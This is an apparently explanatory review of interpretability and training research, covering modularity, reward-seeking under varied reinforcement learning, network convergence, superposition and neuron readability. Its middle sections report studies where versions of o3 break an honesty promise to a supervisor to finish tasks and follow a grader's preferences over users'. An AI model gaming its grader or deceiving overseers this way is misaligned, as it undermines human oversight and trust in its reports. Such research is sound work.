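A theorem about how networks work would have to constrain their structure, for example by showing that they must consist of separate modules. Nayebi proves a weaker result for bets that fall into distinct groups, such as bets about navigation and bets about the weather. An agent with a small average shortfall must remember the distinctions that matter within each group. Nayebi calls this "informational modularity", but the theorem doesn't require separate modules. A memory that mixed both subjects in every unit would satisfy it as long as it kept the necessary information.

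Evidence for physical modules comes from a 2005 paper by Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon, who used simulated evolution to design logic circuits. When the goal stayed the same, the circuits usually worked but had no clear modules. When the goal switched back and forth between related tasks, modular circuits evolved.

In one pair of tasks, a circuit had to detect whether its first two inputs differed and whether its last two inputs differed. One task required a difference in both pairs, and the other required a difference in at least one. A circuit with a separate module for each pair can switch between the tasks by changing only the part that combines the two results, whereas a tangled circuit may need many changes at once. Evolution favoured modular circuits because they adapted quickly, even though a tangled circuit could score just as well on either task.

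The effect depends on the tasks having parts in common, because otherwise no modules would be worth keeping when the goal changed. The selection pressure also differs from the one in the world-model theorems, since it favours circuits that can change easily as well as perform well. Ordinary training mixes many tasks together instead of switching between them, so the result may not carry over to it. When He and colleagues trained one network on seven graph algorithms, related tasks shared components, which is a weaker kind of modularity.

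### Varied rewards and reward-seeking

Language-model developers now use reinforcement learning on many tasks, with automatic graders that score each attempt. Variety usually helps rule out strategies that work for the wrong reason. In one well-known case, an agent trained on game levels learned to run to the right instead of looking for the coin that earned its reward. Putting the coin in different places would have exposed this.

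However, variety may favour a different unwanted strategy, called reward-seeking, in which a model works out what the grader will reward and does that. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) distinguishes reward-seeking from exploiting a reward. A simple game-playing agent can exploit a badly designed score without any concept of reward. A language model can seek reward and still behave as its designers intended, for example if it avoids faking a test result only because it expects the grader to detect it.

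Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. *Physics of RL* uses a toy mathematical model to explore one such pressure and proposes that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely.

A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose each round of training doubles the strength of every strategy that works in that round's environment. Each environment has its own trick, and reasoning about reward works everywhere but starts out 1,000 times weaker than any of the tricks. After 20 rounds in one environment, that environment's trick and the reasoning have both doubled 20 times, so the trick is still 1,000 times stronger. After one round in each of 20 environments instead, each trick has doubled once and the reasoning has doubled 20 times,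 so the reasoning is about 500 times stronger than any trick.

The more carefully built model in *Physics of RL* behaves similarly. Enough extra variety makes reward-seeking dominate even when it starts out rarer, and the amount of variety needed roughly follows a power law.

Both the calculation and the model assume that practice in one environment strengthens the general strategy in the others. Neither determines which general strategy training will favour, because trying to do what the designers want also works everywhere, as long as the graders reward it. Reward-seeking gains an advantage when a grader makes mistakes, but the two strategies produce the same behaviour when the grader is right, so adding more correctly graded tasks does not favour either one.

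### Changing what a model believes about its grader

To tell the two strategies apart, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues gave two copies of a model opposite beliefs (*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, 2026). They trained one copy on invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership values honesty. The documents for the other copy reversed these preferences. If a model is trying to please its grader, the two copies should behave differently.

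The researchers did not simply put the grader's preferences in the prompt, because a model might disbelieve them or recognise the test. One model, for example, identified a stated grader preference as a trap and followed the leadership's preference instead.

They applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a reinforcement-learning run that included no safety training. In one test, the model had promised to be honest with a supervisor but could finish a coding task only by breaking the promise. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

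| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Each figure comes from about 300 attempts, so the growth in the difference is much too large to be due to chance. The individual rates are harder to interpret because, in the early version, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking well below its previous level. Højmark and colleagues suspect that training on so much text about honesty made the model more honest in general. This would affect the difference between the two copies less, since both were trained on text about honesty.

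The researchers also used harmless preferences about coding style, such as whether to use double quotes. Averaged over 14 coding tests, later versions of o3 more often followed the grader's preference over the user's or developer's, though the strength of this trend varied between tests. When the documents described a conflict between two other authorities, the model's preference between them changed comparatively little during training, so it is unlikely that later versions had simply become more responsive to the documents.

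In a second experiment, Højmark and colleagues used gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with public weights. Changing the beliefs shifted behaviour towards the grader's preference by an average of 33 percentage points in the original model and 86 points in a version trained to exploit rewards. Learning to exploit rewards therefore seems to make a model's behaviour depend more on its grader's preferences in other situations as well.

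These experiments show that o3's behaviour came to depend on its beliefs about the grader, which ordinary behavioural tests could not have shown. They do not reveal how the network represents the grader or uses that information. The results are consistent with the prediction about varied training but do not test it, because the versions of o3 differed in their amount of training, and the researchers did not compare training runs with more and less variety.

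The effect may not be general. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 and o3 differ in too many ways for this result to identify the cause. Researchers could test the prediction directly by training copies of one model for equally long on either a few tasks or many, then comparing how strongly each copy responds to new beliefs about its grader.

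## Does stronger optimisation make networks stranger or easier to read?

The theorems about capable agents do not establish whether a person could read what a successful network contains. Some researchers expect networks to become easier to read as they improve, at least up to a point. Others think training can produce a network that gives perfect answers but is disordered inside. Most of the evidence comes from comparing networks by size or performance, which are imperfect proxies for optimisation pressure.

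### Olah's curve

In 2019 the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger reported a prediction by Chris Olah, one of the founders of mechanistic interpretability, about how a network's readability changes with its ability. Olah expected the simplest models to be easy to read and slightly better ones to be harder, because these have room only for confused versions of the concepts they need. As networks approached human ability, their concepts would become clear and familiar, and the networks would become easier to read. Beyond human ability they would become harder to read again, because the most useful concepts would increasingly be ones that people don't have.

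AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, may be an example of the early dip. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports that explanations of its single neurons were less complete and less interpretable than those of its principal components, the directions in which its activations vary most. But AlexNet is only one network, and its design could explain this result rather than its limited ability.

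At the other end of the curve, the AlphaZero concepts that grandmasters studied were unfamiliar but understandable. However, Schut and colleagues had filtered out any concept that an earlier version of the program could not learn, which may have removed the strangest ones.

The curve is hard to test because a language model can be far above human level on one task and below it on another, so the same network might contain both crisp and alien concepts. Almost any single result can also fit a curve that goes down, up and down again.

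### Do good networks converge?

Networks should not become very alien if all capable systems arrive at similar concepts. John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis gives a physical reason to expect that they will. A litre of air contains more than 10²² molecules, but their individual movements make almost no difference to anything a metre away. Temperature and pressure summarise most of what matters at that distance. Any system, human or artificial, that has to predict distant events with limited memory should therefore keep such summaries.

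This argument is about which information is worth keeping, not how a network stores it. The answer also depends on what the system observes. For example, language models share certain periods in how they represent numbers because the text they learn from writes numbers in base ten.

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Huh, Cheung and colleagues proposed that networks converge as they improve, even if some learn from pictures and others from text. They took pictures with captions, and found each picture's nearest neighbours in an image model and its caption's nearest neighbours in a language model. They then scored each pair of models by the share of neighbours the two had in common. With ten neighbours among 1,000 pictures, two unrelated models would share about 1%. Better language models shared more neighbours with the image models, but the scores reached only about 16%.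 Huh and colleagues left open whether the rest was noise or a real difference between the models.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić argued in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) that some of the apparent convergence comes from the measurements. Larger networks can score as more similar even when their representations are unrelated. To correct for this, they compared each score with the scores the same networks got after they shuffled the pairing of inputs. Most of the convergence in measures of overall shape disappeared. Agreement about which inputs are close neighbours remained, but agreement about the exact distances did not.

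Even if two networks matched completely on neighbours, they might not share a mechanism. The Clock and the Pizza, for example, both place numbers on circles but add them differently. Single neurons also match across networks much less than whole layers do. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) compared GPT-2 models trained on the same data from five random starts, and found that only 1% to 5% of neurons consistently had a close match in the other models.

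The features in sparse dictionaries may be more stable than many researchers had thought. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026) assume that a model has a fixed set of basic features. A larger dictionary should then recover more of them, beginning with the most common. For example, if a small dictionary contains "sport", a larger one should contain both "sport" and "tennis" instead of splitting "sport" into pieces. The theory also predicts that dictionaries trained on different texts will share the features that are common in both. These predictions held for dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features, trained on two large embedding models. This suggests that many features are not artifacts of the dictionary's size, but it doesn't show that different models have the same features.

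### Perfect outputs from disordered internals

In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) challenge the assumption that a network that performs well must also have good internal representations. They studied small networks that take the coordinates of a pixel and output its colour, so that each network draws one picture. Some came from Picbreeder, a website whose visitors bred pictures by repeatedly choosing the ones they liked. One of these pictures was a skull, though nobody had set out to breed one. The researchers then used gradient descent to train a network with the same architecture to draw the same skull.

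The two networks produced similar pictures in different ways. In the Picbreeder network, changing one weight could open the skull's mouth, and changing another could make it wink. Similar changes to the trained network distorted the picture in ways that didn't correspond to any part of a face. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's internals fractured because it computes related things separately, such as the two sides of a symmetrical face. They also call them entangled because a single change affects things that should be independent.

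This is the clearest case for the view that direct pressure produces disorder. Gradient descent pushed the network towards one fixed picture, while Picbreeder's visitors kept changing what they wanted. Kashtan and Alon's simulated circuits likewise became modular only when the goals set for them kept changing.

However, a network that draws only one skull gains nothing from being able to open the skull's mouth. Large models train on varied data, so reusing a part in many situations saves space. Kumar and colleagues suspect that large models are fractured too, but their detailed evidence comes from the picture networks. In 2026, Feucht and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B uses the same 28 neurons to add numbers, months and other quantities. This is at least one counterexample, since a fractured network would be more likely to have a separate mechanism for each.

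### How superposition works

For several years, the main reason to expect large networks to be unreadable was superposition, the hypothesis that they store more features than they have dimensions. In 2022 Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic used small networks to study when this would happen. One of these networks compresses five features, x, into two numbers, h, and then tries to recover all five:

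h = Wx

output = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

The columns of W are arrows in a plane, one for each of the five features. When several features were often active at once, the trained network represented the two most important features with perpendicular arrows but did not represent the other three. When features were rarely active, the five arrows pointed to the corners of a pentagon.

Suppose each feature is either 0 or 1, each arrow is 1.2 long and the bias is −0.45. The table gives the approximate outputs.

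| Active features | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 | Output 4 | Output 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 only | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.45 | 1.45 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 0 | 0.45 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The network reconstructs a single active feature correctly because the bias and the ReLU remove the overlap with its neighbours. When features 1 and 3 are active together, the network misses both and partly activates feature 2, an error known as interference. But if each feature is active 1% of the time, two or more are active together on only about 0.1% of inputs, while a network that dropped three features would be wrong on about 3%.

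Each of the two numbers in h responds to several features, so a neuron that held either number would be polysemantic, meaning it would respond to apparently unrelated things. But *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that neurons can become polysemantic in other ways. For example, a layer with two neurons might store two features in perpendicular directions, each lying diagonally between the neurons' axes. Both neurons then respond to both features, even though the features' directions don't overlap.

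Sparse autoencoders became popular because researchers hoped they would undo superposition, but they lose some of the model's information. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting a leading autoencoder at one layer typically made a model perform no better than one trained with less than a tenth or a hundredth of the computation. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues, 2025) uses sparse autoencoders to measure how much superposition a network contains, but they are poor evidence that superposition exists, because training one already assumes that the features are there to find.

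### The argument that neurons were readable all along

Nick Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire, helped find the circuit that introduced superposition to the field. In 2019, he and Olah found a car neuron in InceptionV1, an image classifier, whose output seemed to spread into several unrelated dog neurons. They thought the network was storing information about the car there for later neurons to recover. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata (2026) rejects that interpretation because no later neuron uses that combination of dog neurons. He also knows of no other published circuit with the right structure.

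Another famous neuron in InceptionV1 responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks it was detecting a V shape common to both, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review.

To find out why InceptionV1's last layer had seemed so confusing, Cammarata retrained the network at the same size and on the same data, but with later architectural improvements that engineers had introduced to help deep layers learn. Almost no neurons in the original last layer were interpretable, but 99% to 100% were in the new one. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also broadly readable. Smaller networks used coarser concepts instead of mixing unrelated ones, so a single neuron might respond to all cars, while a larger network had many neurons for particular kinds.

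This result supports only part of Olah's curve. Deep layers became clearer when they could learn better, as the rising part of the curve predicts, but the small networks showed no sign of the dip. It also weakens the case for superposition in the network that made the idea famous. It doesn't show that greater optimisation pressure makes networks clearer, because the improvement came from changing the architecture.

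Cammarata then turned to language models, whose gated neurons each multiply two quantities. The product can be large and positive or large and negative, so a neuron can add its output vector to the residual stream or subtract it. He counts these two cases, or poles, separately. From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. In 2023, an automated project he had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

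Part of the difference depends on what counts as one job. Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixtures to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron's concept branches during training. One neuron began by detecting "iy", then grew to detect "diy" and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". This explanation could be applied too freely, because a patient reader can find a chain between many pairs of topics. Following the neuron through training can test a proposed chain, because the intermediate step should appear before the final one. Cammarata also warns that the percentages change with the threshold for weak activations, and cautions against treating any single cleanliness score as precise.

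The audits are less informative about the end of Olah's curve because they rely on descriptions in ordinary language. An alien concept would either be among the few per cent not understood or be given a rough human label.

### Three tests in November 2026

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) follows up Cammarata's essay with experiments on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the experts' neuron activations to zero each time the model ran raised its loss by only 2.9%. The researchers then traced which earlier components activated each neuron and which later ones used its output, and grouped these connections into "modes". Most neurons had either one mode or one that mattered far more than the rest. For example, a neuron for Colorado had a rare second mode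 for tornadoes.

AI agents wrote a description of each neuron, and the researchers tested the descriptions in three ways. First, a language model used them to predict whether a neuron would be active in a passage, with 95% accuracy when the alternative was random text. This test is lenient, because a description as vague as "places in the western United States" might be good enough for the Colorado neuron. Second, the model used the descriptions to simulate strong activations token by token, which repaired 73% of the repairable damage from ablating the neuron. Third, texts written from the descriptions activated neurons more strongly than anything in 10 billion tokens of ordinary text. The last two results are harder to get from a vague description.

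The first finding agrees with an earlier one. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that MLP neurons describe a model as sparsely as autoencoder features do. A loss increase of 2.9% may still matter, since Bushnaq argued about autoencoders that small increases can correspond to a large amount of training. Tigges and colleagues also accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

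Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons contribute to the output as well as what activates them. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one neuron is active for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, and in both cases it contributes "John" to the output. An automated description of the texts that activate the neuron did not mention the name.

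Shone and Dunlap read these contributions with the J-lens, a technique from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) that identifies concepts a model is ready to put into words. In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most of the network.

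Whether the "John" neuron has one meaning depends on the definition. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* lists several that researchers use, including responding to a coherent set of inputs and playing a single causal role. The neuron apparently plays a single causal role but doesn't respond to a coherent set of inputs. Some of the disagreement about how many neurons have one meaning is therefore about definitions, though differing definitions can't explain why a neuron's effect is so consistent.

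The third test used many more models. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models, with 270 million to 35 billion parameters, must keep on every token to prevent its loss from rising by more than 2.9%. In all four families of dense models, which have no router, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number it needed was still about 20 times as high.

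| Family | Model sizes | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

At one second for each of these neurons, reading how the model processes a single token would take about four hours for the smallest Gemma 3 and more than three days for the largest. A larger model can therefore take longer to read even if its individual parts are clearer.

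inneratom-ai also questions how far the 92.2% figure applies to other models. Tigges and colleagues had left one part of the MLP layers, an expert that is active on every token, untouched. Once it is included, their model keeps about 18% of its active neurons, not 7.8%. In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the router, which had already sorted similar tokens together. inneratom-ai had not yet checked this in the model that Tigges and colleagues used. The study measures sparsity, so it does not test Cammarata's claim that 90% of poles have one main job.

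### Superposition in the stream but not in the neurons

Linsefors (2026) takes an intermediate position in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expecting something like superposition in the residual stream of a well-trained model near its full capacity, but not among the MLP neurons, where researchers had been looking for it. The toy network with the pentagon is compatible with this view, because it stores features in two plain numbers and uses ReLUs only to recover them.

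Linsefors gives four reasons. First, superposition everywhere would create too much interference. Second, correcting the resulting errors probably wouldn't be worth it. Third, the stream needs compression much more than the neurons do. In Llama-3.1-8B, for example, about 459,000 neurons share a stream with 4,096 dimensions. Fourth, when Braun and colleagues split a small language model's weights into pieces, their method found fewer active MLP pieces than there were neurons. If the neurons were doing more jobs than there are neurons, the method should have found more pieces than neurons.

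There is little direct evidence that networks compute in superposition. One toy network appeared to calculate 100 ReLU functions with 50 neurons, but *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* traces the network's advantage to an unintended mixing of the inputs, which also altered the target answers. The advantage disappeared when the researchers removed the mixing.

Language models store more facts than they have neurons. Neurons can make this possible by working in combination, without their meanings overlapping. With 100 neurons for first names and 100 for occupations, a model can represent 10,000 pairs. An essay in the Transformer Circuits Thread, which publishes Anthropic's interpretability research, calls this composition and distinguishes it from superposition. Shone and Dunlap's results fit composition. They usually had to change many neurons to make a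 model get a fact wrong, but most of those neurons represented something related to the fact.

Storing facts does not require readable neurons, however. In *MLPs are Hebbian Memories*, Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026) built an MLP that stores facts without training. They filled its input matrices with random numbers and calculated the output matrix with a formula, so that "France", for example, leads to "Paris". Storing F facts takes a number of parameters proportional to F log F, the best possible rate and close to the rate others have measured in language models. The MLP's neurons respond to random mixtures of inputs, so there is no reason to expect them to have meanings. If neurons in trained models do have meanings, those meanings must come from how the models learn or from what they do besides storing facts.

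### Readable parts and an understood whole

The first critics of Cammarata's essay mostly doubted that readable neurons would help researchers understand the whole network. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post* summarises three of their responses. Chris Potts of Stanford University considered the essay little more than a hunch and said it did not make the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of ARC wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Neel Nanda, now at Google DeepMind, found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the big picture. Cammarata agreed that the work was not a full solution and said it was still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

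The November experiments partly answer Potts's doubts, because they provide measurements where there had been only a hunch. He was not defending the alternative either, since his *Methodological disaster zone* repeats the criticism that sparse autoencoders do worse than simple baselines on AxBench, a test of methods for detecting and steering concepts.

Hilton's objection is harder to answer. There is no agreed way to measure how much of a network people understand, so the 0.01% figure is best read as a judgement. But small networks support the distinction behind it. In ARC's 432-parameter network and in the networks that combine permutations, good descriptions of single units did not explain the whole network. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B has far more neurons, and good descriptions of most of them would still leave open whether people understood the whole model.

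A description that works on ordinary text may also fail to cover what a neuron does on a prompt unlike any in the test set, which is where people need it most. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) recalls that one original aim of interpretability research was to anticipate harmful behaviour in unexpected situations.

Readable neurons are already useful without a complete explanation. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap used selected neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than a keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They also helped show that most of the "unlearning" methods tested, which are meant to make a model forget dangerous knowledge, seem to hide it rather than remove it.

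Ten days after Shone and Dunlap published these results, Anthropic's interpretability team changed its priorities. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, had earlier written of a "tantalizing possibility" that researchers would understand the inner workings of AI systems before they became overwhelmingly powerful. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey reports that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, and that the team will concentrate on safety work that can produce benefits within 18 months. Tools that translate a model's internal activity into text have been more successful. Anthropic now uses them for some of its monitoring, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

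A team that wants results within 18 months might drop a goal it still thinks is achievable in ten years, so the decision doesn't show that full understanding is impossible. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* grants that the pursuit of full understanding might fail but argues for continuing it, starting with small models, whose recurring patterns might make larger ones easier to explain. Still, Anthropic's team has spent years on the problem and has full access to some of the strongest models, so its judgement is substantial evidence that readable neurons have not yet brought researchers close to a complete explanation.
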